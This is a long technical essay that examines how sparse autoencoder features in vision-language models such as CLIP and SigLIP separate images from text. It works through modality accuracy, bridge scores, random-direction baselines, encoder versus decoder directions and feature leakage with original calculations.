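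They also don't mention whether they measured accuracy on held-out embeddings. This probably makes little difference, since fitting the classifier sets only its threshold and which side counts as "image". Suppose images and texts have identical distributions along some direction, and someone picks the best threshold for a sample of 10,000 of each. The standard large-sample formula for the greatest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions gives an average accuracy of about 0.506 instead of 0.5. With only 100 of each, the average would be about 0.56, so the issue is serious only for small samples.

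It is also unclear which of a feature's two vectors they used, the encoder or the decoder. They describe projecting onto the "concept direction", language they use elsewhere for the rows of the decoder matrix D, so they probably used the decoder vector. Liu and Deng found that the two vectors can differ considerably in language models, so a test on the encoder vector might give different accuracies for the same features.

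The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which SAEs some examples come from. The SAEs in the training details have 4,096 features, but two of the illustrated features are numbered above 5,000, so they seem to come from larger SAEs.

The researchers trained their SAEs with Overcomplete, a public software library. The Kempner Institute documents the library's functions for measuring reconstruction error and sparsity, and for matching the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, but these functions don't include a modality classifier. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the library's introductory page, *Overcomplete is a Vision-based SAE Toolbox*, has a short training example and links to notebooks on SAE variants, metrics and visualisation. None of the notebook titles mentions the modality test. The library therefore helps with retraining the SAEs but doesn't resolve the questions about thresholds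 and class balance.

A comparison with random directions would also have helped, but the researchers report none. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is usually almost orthogonal to any given direction, including the modality direction. A feature could therefore be nearly orthogonal to the modality direction simply because training did little to orient it, especially if it activates on only a few inputs. If random directions gave a similar histogram of accuracies, the near-chance features would need no special explanation.

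### Features that work in pairs

If most features activate for only one modality, the SAE needs some other way to represent what a photograph and its caption have in common. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that the common meaning lies in pairs of features, one for images and one for text. To find these pairs, they define a bridge score for an image feature i and a text feature j:

bridge score = E[z_i(image) × z_j(text)] × cos(d_i, d_j)

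The first factor is their co-activation, which is the product of feature i's activation on an image and feature j's activation on the matching caption, averaged over all matched pairs. The second factor is the cosine between the two features' directions. Two features get a high score only if they tend to activate on the same image-caption pairs and point in similar directions.

One SigLIP feature activates for pictures that contain many disorganised things, such as a pile of toys. Its highest bridge scores are with text features for captions about a large group of vases, several sandwiches, or a line of briefcases. The objects differ, but each caption describes several of them. The researchers take this as a hint that the model has a representation of "several" that works across images and text. However, they selected this example to illustrate the method and don't report how often the highest-scoring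 pairs make sense.

Unlike the modality score and modality accuracy, the bridge score depends on which caption belongs to which image. However, shuffling the captions would not reduce it to zero, because activations are never negative and common features activate together by coincidence. Suppose two unrelated features each activate at strength 1 on a random 20% of inputs. Their co-activation is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, whereas two rare features that always activate together, at strength 1 on the same 1% of matched pairs, have a co-activation of only 0.01.

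The cosine can correct this, but not reliably. If it is 0.6 for the rare pair and 0.1 for the unrelated pair, the bridge scores are 0.006 and 0.004, and the rare pair ranks higher. If the unrelated pair's cosine is 0.2, its score rises to 0.008 and it ranks higher instead. As defined, the bridge score favours features with high energy. Subtracting the co-activation expected by coincidence, which is the product of the two average activations, would solve the problem, because the unrelated pair's score would drop to zero and the rare pair would keep nearly all of its score.

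The cosine also connects the bridge score to the modality test. Suppose an image feature and a text feature have the same content but point in opposite directions along the line that separates the modalities. If each has a component of 0.6 along that line and 0.8 along the shared content, the cosine between them is 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28. If the component along the line is 0.2, the cosine is 0.92. Features in pairs with high bridge scores should therefore tend to have small components along that line.

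This gives a way to test the researchers' interpretation of near-chance accuracy. If features near 0.5 encode shared meaning, they should have strong partners in the other modality, and shuffling the captions should weaken these pairings. Features that score near 0.5 for some other reason, such as the one for speculation in captions, should have no strong partner. The researchers had both measures for the same SAEs but don't report how a feature's accuracy relates to its bridge scores.

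## What a given accuracy means

Papadimitriou and colleagues used a feature's accuracy as a proxy for its angle to the modality direction, with 0.5 meaning a right angle and 1 meaning alignment. We can check this by calculating the accuracy expected at each angle. The examples use a space like CLIP's, with 512 dimensions and the gap of 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured between the average image and text embeddings. Calculations without a named source are original and hold only under their stated assumptions.

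### The largest gap between two curves

Project every embedding onto a feature. For each threshold t, let F_image(t) be the share of images with a projection of t or less, and let F_text(t) be the same share for texts. These two curves are the cumulative distributions of the projections. With images on the high side, modality accuracy is the average of 1 − F_image(t) and F_text(t). Choosing the best threshold and the best side gives

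best accuracy = ½ × (1 + the largest value of |F_text(t) − F_image(t)|)

Suppose texts average 0.100 on some feature and images average 0.177, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 90% of the texts and 10% of the images lie below the halfway point of 0.1385. The gap between the cumulative curves is 0.8 there, so the accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.90.

Statisticians call the difference at a given threshold the Youden index. Its largest value over all thresholds is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) points out that the Youden index doesn't depend on class sizes, because it uses only shares within each class.

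By this formula, the best accuracy is never below 0.5. It equals 0.5 only if the two curves coincide everywhere, which means that image and text values along the feature have the same average, spread and distribution shape. Being at exactly 90° to the modality direction guarantees only equal averages, so such a feature can still score above 0.5.

### From accuracy to angle

Let G be the distance between the average image and text embeddings. Along a feature at an angle θ to the modality direction, the two averages are G × |cos θ| apart. If the projections are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ for both modalities, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and

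accuracy = Φ(G × |cos θ| / 2σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. With G = 0.82 and σ = 0.03, the formula gives:

| Accuracy | Distance between the averages along the feature | Angle to the modality direction | Share of the feature's squared length along the modality direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.008 | 89.5° | 0.01% |
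| 0.75 | 0.040 | 87.2° | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.077 | 84.6° | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.140 | 80.2° | 2.9% |

A feature can therefore have high accuracy without being closely aligned with the modality direction. A feature that tells images from text 99% of the time can be within ten degrees of a right angle to that direction, with 97% of its squared length pointing elsewhere. This is possible because the average image and text embeddings are 0.82 apart, which is 27 standard deviations, and a small fraction of that distance is enough to separate the two groups.

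Accuracies above 0.99 hardly distinguish one angle from another. A feature at 70° would misclassify about one embedding in 600,000, and a feature at 0° would misclassify none. The exact number depends on the tails of the distributions, which may not be normal, but a measured accuracy of 1 would fit a wide range of angles in any case.

This example helps with an inconsistency in the 2025 paper. According to its abstract, many features lie close to the subspace that defines modality, but according to its introduction, a large proportion are almost orthogonal to it. "Almost orthogonal" is the better description here, but it applies to good modality classifiers as well as bad ones, so it is weak evidence that a feature encodes shared meaning.

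### How widely real embeddings spread

The table depends on σ, and published measurements of CLIP support a value of about 0.03. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of image embeddings and 0.51 between pairs of text embeddings. For vectors of length 1, subtracting the average cosine from 1 gives the total variance, summed over all dimensions. Dividing by 512 and taking the square root gives an average spread of

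√(0.53 / 512) ≈ 0.032 for images, and √(0.49 / 512) ≈ 0.031 for texts

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) provides a second check, using CLIP's embeddings before the model scales them to length 1. The average image embedding was 0.94 times as long as the overall spread of the images around it, and the ratio for text was 1.03. If the spread of the images is 1, a typical image embedding has length √(1 + 0.94²) ≈ 1.37, so rescaling reduces the spread to 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Dividing by √512 gives 0.032 again, and the same steps give 0.031 for text. Both teams used CLIP and COCO, so their agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the figure applies to other models.

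These are averages over all directions, and individual directions differ a lot. Levi and Gilboa found that a few of CLIP's coordinates vary far more than the rest, so the embeddings of each modality form a stretched and tilted ellipsoid. Features at the same angle can therefore have very different accuracies. At 84.6°, accuracy is 0.995 if σ is 0.015, 0.90 if σ is 0.03, and 0.74 if σ is 0.06.

An SAE reduces its error most by learning directions along which embeddings vary a lot, so its high-energy features probably have larger spreads than average. That would put them closer to the modality direction than the table suggests. With σ = 0.06, an accuracy of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 79.2° and 0.99 to 70.1°, which is still far from alignment. Anyone can compute the angle directly from the two average embeddings and the feature's direction.

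### What a random direction would score

The 2025 experiment lacked a comparison with random directions, but we can calculate one. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) explains that, for a large number of dimensions n, the angle between two random directions is approximately normally distributed around 90°, with a standard deviation of 1/√n radians. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 2.5°.

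The cosine between a random direction and the modality direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. Half of all random directions have a cosine smaller than 0.6745 × 0.044 ≈ 0.030 in absolute value, so the median angle is about 88.3°. Putting this cosine into the formula gives the median accuracy:

Φ(0.82 × 0.030 / 0.06) ≈ Φ(0.41) ≈ 0.66

The full distribution is wide:

| Accuracy | Share of random directions |
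|---|---|
| 0.55 or less | about 1 in 6 |
| 0.75 or more | about 1 in 4 |
| 0.90 or more | about 1 in 30 |
| 0.99 or more | about 1 in 9,000 |

Using the measured spreads of 0.031 and 0.032 instead of 0.03 lowers the median slightly, to 0.65. This baseline depends on the size of the gap relative to the total spread, not on the number of dimensions. In a larger space, a random direction is usually closer to orthogonal to the gap, which moves its accuracy toward chance. But if the total variance stays the same, each direction also gets a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel.

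An SAE with 4,096 random directions would have about 675 features, or one in six, with an accuracy of 0.55 or below and, most likely, none or one at 0.99 or above. This baseline could account for the near-chance features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, but not for the many that classify modality very accurately. Unless well over one in six of their features are near chance, the "substantial number" they report needs no explanation beyond chance. The one-in-six figure is based on CLIP's gap and spread and would have to be recalculated for the other three models.

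Sharma and Saxena found an average modality AUC of 0.500 for 460 random axes. This is consistent with the baseline, because AUCs above and below 0.5 cancel out in the average. Under the same assumptions, a random direction at the median angle has an AUC of 0.72 or 0.28, depending on which way it points, but an accuracy of 0.66 either way. If they had replaced every AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, the average in this example would have been about 0.72.

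The reported average AUC is a little closer to 0.5 than the example predicts. An average of 460 independent AUCs with this much variation would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.01. The closer result could be luck, or the paper's random axes may have separated the modalities less well than the example assumes. The individual AUCs, or their standard deviation, would show which.

### Equal averages with unequal spreads

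Suppose a feature is at exactly 90° to the modality direction, with a spread of 0.03 for texts and 0.06 for images. Texts and images then have the same average on the feature, and the AUC is 0.5. The best single threshold is 0.041 above that average, with 91% of texts below it and 25% of images above it, for an accuracy of 0.58. Someone who converted 0.58 into an angle with the equal-spread formula would get 89.2° and wrongly conclude that the averages differ.

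A single threshold isn't the best rule here. Calling an embedding a text if it lies within 0.041 of the average on either side, and an image otherwise, gives an accuracy of 0.66. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) notes more generally that a rule of the form "above the threshold" may not discriminate best. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) compares the two kinds of rule for normal distributions with unequal spreads, and the more flexible rule performs better.

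A different way of fitting the classifier would give this feature a score of exactly 0.5. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average embedding. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a loss greater than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimises) and squared error are both convex.

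The proof in one direction is short:

1. Take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, its average loss on images is at least the loss it would have if every image were replaced by the average image. The same is true of texts.
2. Because the predictor is linear, its average output on a modality equals its output on that modality's average embedding.
3. If the two average embeddings are the same, the predictor has the same average output for both modalities. A constant prediction with that value would do at least as well.

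The converse is that if the averages differ at all, some linear predictor beats every constant under cross-entropy.

The theorem doesn't apply to thresholded accuracy because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. A prediction on the wrong side of the threshold counts as one mistake however far off it is, so the 75% of images misclassified in the example all count equally. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more, and when the averages are equal, the penalties always outweigh the gains. Logistic regression would therefore give every embedding a probability of 0.5. The same feature scores 0.5 with logistic regression and 0.58 with the best threshold.

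The theorem also explains why an embedding can keep most of its content after linear classifiers can no longer detect a category in it. Belrose and colleagues equalised the average embeddings of men's and women's biographies in BERT, a language model, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, but accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

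More flexible classifiers can sometimes separate classes that have equal averages. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomials, showing that no polynomial predictor of degree N can beat a constant if the averages of all products of up to N coordinates are the same across classes. In the example, images and texts have different average squares, so a quadratic predictor could tell them apart to some extent.

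### Small samples and unequal classes

When images and texts have identical distributions, fitting the threshold to n of each raises the average accuracy from 0.5 to about

0.5 + 0.61/√n

This formula gives the 0.56 mentioned earlier for 100 of each. At that sample size, about one feature in 20 would reach about 0.60 by chance, so testing thousands of features would produce hundreds that look slightly informative about modality. You can't tell this from the accuracy alone. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) explains that the Youden index measures the size of an effect without adjusting for sample size, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test multiplies the gap by the square root of the sample size.

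Measuring accuracy on held-out embeddings removes the bias. Even without this step, the bias would be only about 0.001 with all 600,000 embeddings from the 2025 experiment, evenly divided.

Unequal classes distort plain accuracy, the share of all embeddings that the classifier labels correctly. Besides letting the constant answer "text" score 83%, COCO's five captions per image make weak features almost impossible to distinguish from useless ones. For normal distributions with equal spreads, choosing the threshold that maximises plain accuracy gives:

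| Accuracy with equal weight on both classes | Plain accuracy with five texts per image |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.833 |
| 0.66 | 0.836 |
| 0.90 | 0.934 |

The median random direction, at 0.66, would beat always answering "text" by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Its best threshold labels more than 94% of the images as text, because a lower threshold would catch more images but misclassify too many of the far more numerous texts. A histogram of plain accuracies would therefore put useless and moderately informative features in the same bar, and a reader who took 0.5 as chance would find no features near it.

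### Many weak features together

Weak signals add up across features, just as they do across the coordinates of a whole embedding. Suppose 100 features each have an accuracy of 0.55, and their projections are normally distributed and, within each modality, independent with equal spreads. Adding the projections, with signs chosen so that images score higher on average, gives an accuracy of Φ(√100 × 0.126) ≈ 0.90, where Φ is the standard normal CDF and Φ(0.126) ≈ 0.55. Reaching 0.99 would take about 343 such features.

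In the running example, each of the 100 features is at 89.5° to the modality direction. If the features are at right angles to one another, the set as a whole is much less neutral than its members, because their sum is at 84.7° to the modality direction, and the table above gives an accuracy of about 0.90 for that angle.

Independence is a strong assumption, since Levi and Gilboa found considerable correlations between CLIP's coordinates, and SAE features can overlap too. If every pair of the 100 features had a correlation of 0.1 within each modality, with the signs chosen as before, the sum's accuracy would be only 0.65. Other correlations could raise the accuracy instead, so the only reliable way to measure how well the set separates images from text is to train a classifier on it.

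There is also a limit to how many orthogonal directions can be neutral, because the squared cosines between the modality direction and any 512 mutually orthogonal directions add up to 1. If they were all equal, each direction would score about 0.73 with σ = 0.03. For most directions to score near 0.5, a few must account for most of the gap. Levi and Gilboa found something close to this in CLIP's own coordinates, nine of which act as "tags" for image or text. When the gap is concentrated like this, the geometry makes the remaining coordinates score lower, whatever they encode.

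The 4,096 features of an SAE can't all be orthogonal in a space of this size, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly. Many could be nearly orthogonal to the modality direction while others cluster around it.

### Directions without content

A feature whose values vary randomly, independent of the input's content and modality, has the same distribution for images and texts, so the two cumulative curves coincide and the accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this feature from one for "dog" that responds equally to photographs of dogs and sentences about them, because it depends only on the distributions.

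Some evidence suggests that CLIP has directions with almost no useful content. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) looked for directions along which embeddings hardly vary. They calculated the variation separately for images and texts, averaged the two, and removed every principal direction with less than about 0.025% of the total. In ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 512 dimensions, this removed 14 directions and left accuracy on ImageNet photographs unchanged at 85.2%, counting a photograph as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. In the larger ViT-L/14, it removed 164 of 768 directions, and accuracy went from 91.2% to 91.1%. Removing 164 random directions instead lowered it to 89.3%. The images with the largest components along the removed directions were mostly placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

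Grzywaczewski and colleagues didn't measure how well these directions classify modality. Low variation doesn't guarantee a score near chance, because the image and text averages must also be almost equal. In the 512-dimensional model, a direction below their cut-off has a spread of less than about 0.011. At that spread, a difference of 0.003 between the averages gives an accuracy of 0.55, whereas the running example needs a difference of 0.008 for the same accuracy. A direction can therefore be useless for recognising objects and still classify modality well.

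Other near-chance directions do affect the model's performance. After subtracting each modality's average embedding, Sharma and Saxena found directions that barely distinguished images from text but had a median effect of 0.0707 on classification, while 95% of random directions had an effect below 0.0015. For retrieval, the figures were 0.0083 and 0.0012. These directions and pure noise have similar modality accuracy, and Sharma and Saxena could tell them apart only by measuring their effects on a task.

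## Why a feature can fire for one modality and still score near chance

Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that activate almost exclusively for one modality, even though the features' directions classify modality little better than guessing. They attribute this to how an SAE selects features, and call it the projection effect. The cause matters because only some explanations allow these features to encode meaning shared across modalities.

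### The projection effect

Because the selection rule keeps only the highest scores, a feature's activations depend on its rare high scores, not its typical ones. If texts tend to score slightly higher than images, most of the scores it keeps may come from texts, even though the two sets of scores overlap almost completely. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this "modality-skewed thresholding".

In their post for the Kempner Institute, Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate the effect with one feature. They plot its dot products with text and image embeddings. The two sets of scores overlap heavily, so the feature's direction separates the modalities poorly. But only text embeddings score above the activation threshold, so the feature fires only for text. The post doesn't give the feature's accuracy, and one example isn't enough to tell how common the pattern is.

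BatchTopK ends up with one fixed firing threshold for all embeddings. Under plain TopK, the threshold would differ for each embedding, depending on how strongly the other features scored.

### How large a difference the effect needs

Neither the paper nor the post calculates how far apart the modalities must be, so the calculations below are original. They assume that a feature's scores are normally distributed within each modality, and that the same vector is used to classify modality and to determine when the feature activates.

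If the threshold is set three standard deviations above the lower-scoring modality's average, about 0.13% of that modality's inputs exceed it. This rate is realistic for the 2025 SAEs, where five of 4,096 features are active per embedding, so the average feature activates on 0.12% of inputs.

| Difference between the modalities | Modality accuracy | Activation rate, favoured to other modality |
|---|---|---|
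| Averages 0.25 standard deviations apart | 0.55 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Averages 1.07 standard deviations apart | 0.70 | 20 to 1 |
| Equal averages, favoured modality spread 1.3 times as wide | 0.53 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Equal averages, favoured modality spread 1.56 times as wide | 0.55 | 20 to 1 |
| Averages 0.25 apart and favoured modality spread 1.3 times as wide | 0.56 | 13 to 1 |

If activations are about equally strong in both modalities, a ratio of 2.2 to 1 gives a modality score of 0.69 or 0.31, which is too balanced to call the feature unimodal. A ratio of 20 to 1 gives 0.95 or 0.05, roughly where Dhimoïla and colleagues start to classify features as unimodal, although they average squared activations. With equal spreads, a feature needs an accuracy of about 0.70 to reach such a score.

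A feature that activates almost exclusively on text needs a larger gap between its text and image averages. Suppose it activates on 0.24% of texts and on only one image in 300,000. Its threshold is then 2.8 standard deviations above the text average and 4.5 above the image average. The averages are therefore 1.7 standard deviations apart, which gives an accuracy of 0.80.

Even at a threshold of four standard deviations, the shift that gives an accuracy of 0.55 makes a feature activate only 2.8 times as often for one modality as for the other. The ratio is lower for features that activate more often. The 512 features with the most energy each activate on about 1% of inputs, if all activations are equally strong. That rate corresponds to a threshold of 2.34 standard deviations, where the same shift produces a ratio of only 1.9 to 1. Yet the split by modality is sharpest among these high-energy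 features.

A small difference in averages therefore can't explain features that score near 0.5 and activate almost exclusively for one modality. But the researchers' claim holds up better when expressed as an angle. In the running example, where the gap is 0.82 and the spread is 0.03, a shift of 1.07 standard deviations puts a feature at 87.8° to the modality direction. A feature can be "almost orthogonal" to modality and still activate 20 times as often for one modality, but its accuracy won't be near chance.

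Unequal spreads are a more promising cause, since the high scores come mostly from the modality that varies more. CLIP's image and text embeddings have almost the same spread on average, but their spreads differ in some directions, as the two coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues used to separate them show. Whether SAE features have spread ratios of 1.3 or 1.56 would have to be measured.

### Rare content

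The assumption of normal distributions is weakest for the highest scores, because a feature's own content produces many of them. Suppose a feature activates on 2% of images, those containing dogs, and on no captions. Everywhere else, images and captions have the same distribution of projections. The feature's modality score is 1. The best possible classifier labels the inputs with high projections as images and everything else as text, so its accuracy is

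½ × (0.02 + 1) = 0.51

Suppose a feature fires on 2% of images and no captions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, no threshold gives an accuracy above 0.51, because the feature is inactive on the other 98% of images, just as it is on every caption. To reach 0.55, it would have to fire on 10% of images.

The 2% figure is close to what we would expect for the high-energy features in the 2025 SAEs. If such a feature activates on about 1% of all inputs, and those inputs are all images, it activates on about 2% of images. The modality score excludes inputs that don't activate the feature, but they make up about 99% of the inputs used to measure modality accuracy, so the two measures can disagree without contradiction. When a feature this rare does classify modality perfectly, nearly all of that accuracy must come from inputs that don't activate it.

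A rare feature for "dog in a photograph" should score close to 0.5, just as a feature for dogs in any form would. Near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't make a rare feature a better candidate for shared meaning.

Dhimoïla and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages a feature to activate equally on an image and its caption. They argue that this wouldn't automatically push the feature's modality accuracy towards 0.5, because features activate so rarely that the effect on the whole distribution is negligible.

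Rarity explains the low accuracy but not why the dog captions fail to activate the feature. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that images and texts encode "dog" in different directions, so the SAE may have a separate feature for the captions.

### Detecting a feature and writing it back

A feature's encoder weights may also respond to modality while its decoder direction, which Papadimitriou and colleagues apparently tested, does not. Such a feature can activate for one modality and still score 0.5.

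Neuroscientists have met the same problem when interpreting classifiers of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish extraction filters from activation patterns. A filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the data, while a pattern gives the signal's strength in each measurement channel. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because the second channel contains none of the signal.

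A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so it can put a large weight on a channel that contains no signal. In their next example, two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and 0 in the second. Within each class, the first channel has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier uses the weights (1, 2), giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The first channel alone would classify 93% of cases correctly, the second 50%, and the weighted sum 99%.

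Haufe and colleagues also prove that, for a single filter, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. In the example, the output is the first channel plus twice the second, so its covariance with the second channel is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, and the pattern is again (1, 0).

An SAE's encoder weights act as a filter and its decoder direction as a pattern, although the theorem doesn't carry over exactly because the selection rule isn't linear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding's first coordinate is 0.41 for photographs and −0.41 for sentences, and its second is 0.3 for anything about dogs and 0 otherwise. A feature has the decoder direction (0, 1), the encoder weights (1, 1) and an activation threshold of 0.5:

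| Input | Encoder score | Active? | Projection on the decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.71 | yes | 0.3 |
| Photo of a bus | 0.41 | no | 0 |
| Sentence about a dog | −0.11 | no | 0.3 |
| Sentence about a bus | −0.41 | no | 0 |

The modality score is 1. If dogs are equally common in photographs and sentences, the accuracy is 0.5 on the decoder direction and 1 on the encoder direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues' interpretation would be right in this case, because the decoder direction represents dogs in either modality, even though the SAE uses it only for photographs.

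The encoder and decoder vectors don't have to differ this much. In the running example, the decoder can be at exactly 90° to the modality direction while the encoder leans about two degrees from the decoder towards that direction. This shifts the averages by 1.07 standard deviations, which produces the 20-to-1 ratio, even though the cosine between the two vectors is still 0.999.

Measured angles between encoder and decoder vectors are far larger than two degrees. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average cosine of 0.57, or about 55°, for SAEs trained on text embeddings. Liu and Deng found an average of about 0.8, or 37°, for Gemma-2-9B. Neither measurement comes from a vision-language model or shows in which direction the encoder differs from the decoder. Still, the angles in these SAEs are more than large enough for an encoder to detect modality.

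*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes a related failure. An SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature because this helps reconstruction, while the matching encoder weights almost never produce an activation large enough for TopK to keep. A test of decoder directions would count the feature as found, although the SAE hardly ever uses it.

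### Leakage from a strong modality feature

Decoder directions can also make a feature seem more closely tied to modality than it is. If an SAE reconstructs an embedding perfectly, the embedding's projection on feature i is

p_i = z_i + Σ z_j × cos(d_i, d_j)

where the sum runs over all the other active features j. Even when feature i is inactive, so that z_i = 0, its projection picks up a share of every active feature whose direction isn't orthogonal to its own.

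This leakage matters most when the other feature is strong and activates on nearly every input of one modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a group of high-energy text-only features in one SAE that together fit this description. The features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 with one another and never activated together, but at least one was active on 46% of all inputs, which is 92% of the texts if half the inputs were texts. The researchers describe such features as small variations around a single text bias, and found similar groups in every model they tested.

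Suppose that every text contains a feature of this kind at strength 0.6, and that a "dog" feature has a cosine of 0.1 with it. This raises the text projections on "dog" by 0.06. With a spread of 0.03, the accuracy is 0.84, even if the SAE activates the feature equally for photographs of dogs and sentences about them. A cosine of 0.05 gives an accuracy of 0.69, and cosines of that size arise between random directions in 512 dimensions.

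The encoder can cancel the leak, as the filter in Haufe and colleagues' first example cancels the heartbeat. It points about six degrees away from the decoder direction, which makes its dot product with the text feature zero. Accuracy is then 0.84 on the decoder and 0.5 on the encoder.

Leakage can even reverse the expected result. If an image-only feature has a positive cosine with the strong text feature, texts will have higher projections on it than images, although only images activate it. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that, in SAEs trained without their penalty, a significant number of unimodal features classify for the opposite modality. Leakage would produce this result, though they don't attribute it to leakage.

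Separate encoder weights can't be responsible there, because their SAEs use matching pursuit, which selects one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution from the embedding, and scores the remaining features on what is left. It uses the same decoder direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct its contribution. Subtracting the strong text feature also removes what it adds to the image-only feature's projection, so the image-only feature can stay inactive on texts even though its projection on the original embeddings is higher for texts than for images.

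*From Flat to Hierarchical* applied matching pursuit to the same four models as the 2025 study. Matching pursuit selected modality-specific features in the early steps and shared ones later. For an image of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah", it might first select different features and then select the same "zebra" feature for both. This suggests that the selection method contributes to the split between image and text features. But an SAE trained with matching pursuit also learns different directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

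### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

A feature that distinguishes images from text can score near chance because the content it responds to is rare. Measuring accuracy only on inputs with that content would show whether this is happening. For a feature that responds to dogs in photographs but not in captions, accuracy would rise from 0.51 on all inputs to 1 on inputs about dogs. It would stay at 0.5 for a feature that represents dogs equally in both.

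The inputs should come from independent labels, such as a list of which photographs and captions involve dogs, because choosing them by the feature's activations would bias the result. For example, projections might have the same normal distribution for photographs and captions, with a correlation of 0.5 within matched pairs. If we keep only pairs in which the photograph is more than three standard deviations above the mean, their captions average about 1.6 standard deviations above it. A threshold at three standard deviations would then separate these photographs from their captions with an accuracy of 0.97, even though the full distributions are the same.

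Measuring accuracy on the encoder and decoder vectors separately would test the other two explanations. If the encoder detects modality, it will be much more accurate than the decoder. If a strong modality feature leaks into the decoder direction and the encoder cancels it, the decoder will be more accurate. Recording which modality gets higher values would also identify features that classify for the opposite modality.

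Measuring the spread of each modality along each feature would show whether the ratios of 1.3 or more in the first table occur in practice. The measurement should leave out the inputs that activate the feature, because a few of them can inflate the ratio. If 2% of images lie five standard deviations above the rest, the image spread is 1.22 times as wide as the text spread, even when the other images and all the texts have the same distribution.

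Papadimitriou and colleagues report none of these measurements. They measure how tightly each modality clusters, but for whole embeddings rather than individual features. Dhimoïla and colleagues come closest, plotting image and text projections for two features, one high in energy and one low. They shade the matched pairs in which the image or the caption activates the feature, but give no accuracy for those pairs. Both features are bimodal, so the plots don't cover unimodal features. We know of no other published source for these measurements, though one may exist.

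## A sparse autoencoder trained to find shared features

The split between image features and text features may come partly from how researchers train SAEs. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, and training for reconstruction alone does not favor features that images and text share. Dhimoïla and colleagues changed the training to favor shared features. They trained SAEs with and without this change on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, using six dual encoders: two sizes of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP2. They compared the results in four ways, one of which was classifying modality with single features.

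### Equal energy in both modalities

Their starting point is the iso-energy assumption: a feature that images and text truly share has the same average squared activation in both. For feature i,

E_image(z_i²) = E_text(z_i²)

They treat an image and its caption as two expressions of the same few concepts, so a concept that appears in both should be equally strong in each.

Real captions often break this rule. Suppose 40% of photographs show sky but only 4% of captions mention it. A "sky" feature that responds to pictures and words in the same way would have ten times as much energy on images. Equal energy doesn't guarantee shared meaning either. The earlier feature that fires equally for pictures of dogs and sentences about buses meets the condition, and so does a feature that is active at the same strength on every input.

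Dhimoïla and colleagues apply the assumption loosely, counting a feature as bimodal if images supply between 5% and 95% of its energy. A bimodal feature can therefore have up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. The "sky" feature, with a modality score of 0.91, would count as bimodal. They report that most features score close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so the exact cut-offs matter little.

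### Matching pursuit with a small penalty

The SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. Each step picks the feature with the largest projection in absolute value, and the main experiments use 20 steps. This avoids the false positive in the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For the embedding (0.8, 0.6), matching pursuit picks the second feature, and nothing remains to activate the first. No step can make the reconstruction worse. However, nothing discourages the SAE from learning near-duplicate features. In the CLIP SAE, the two most similar features had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.51 in a TopK SAE.

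The training loss adds a small term to the usual reconstruction error:

loss = reconstruction error + β × alignment loss

alignment loss = −(1/b) × Σ cos(code of image k, code of caption k)

The sum runs over the b matched pairs in a batch, and a code is the full list of an input's activations. The loss falls when an image and its caption activate the same features in similar proportions.

This penalty is stricter than the iso-energy assumption behind it. Iso-energy compares averages, which would stay the same if the captions were shuffled. The penalty compares each image with its own caption, so the feature that responds to pictures of dogs and sentences about buses would do very little to reduce it.

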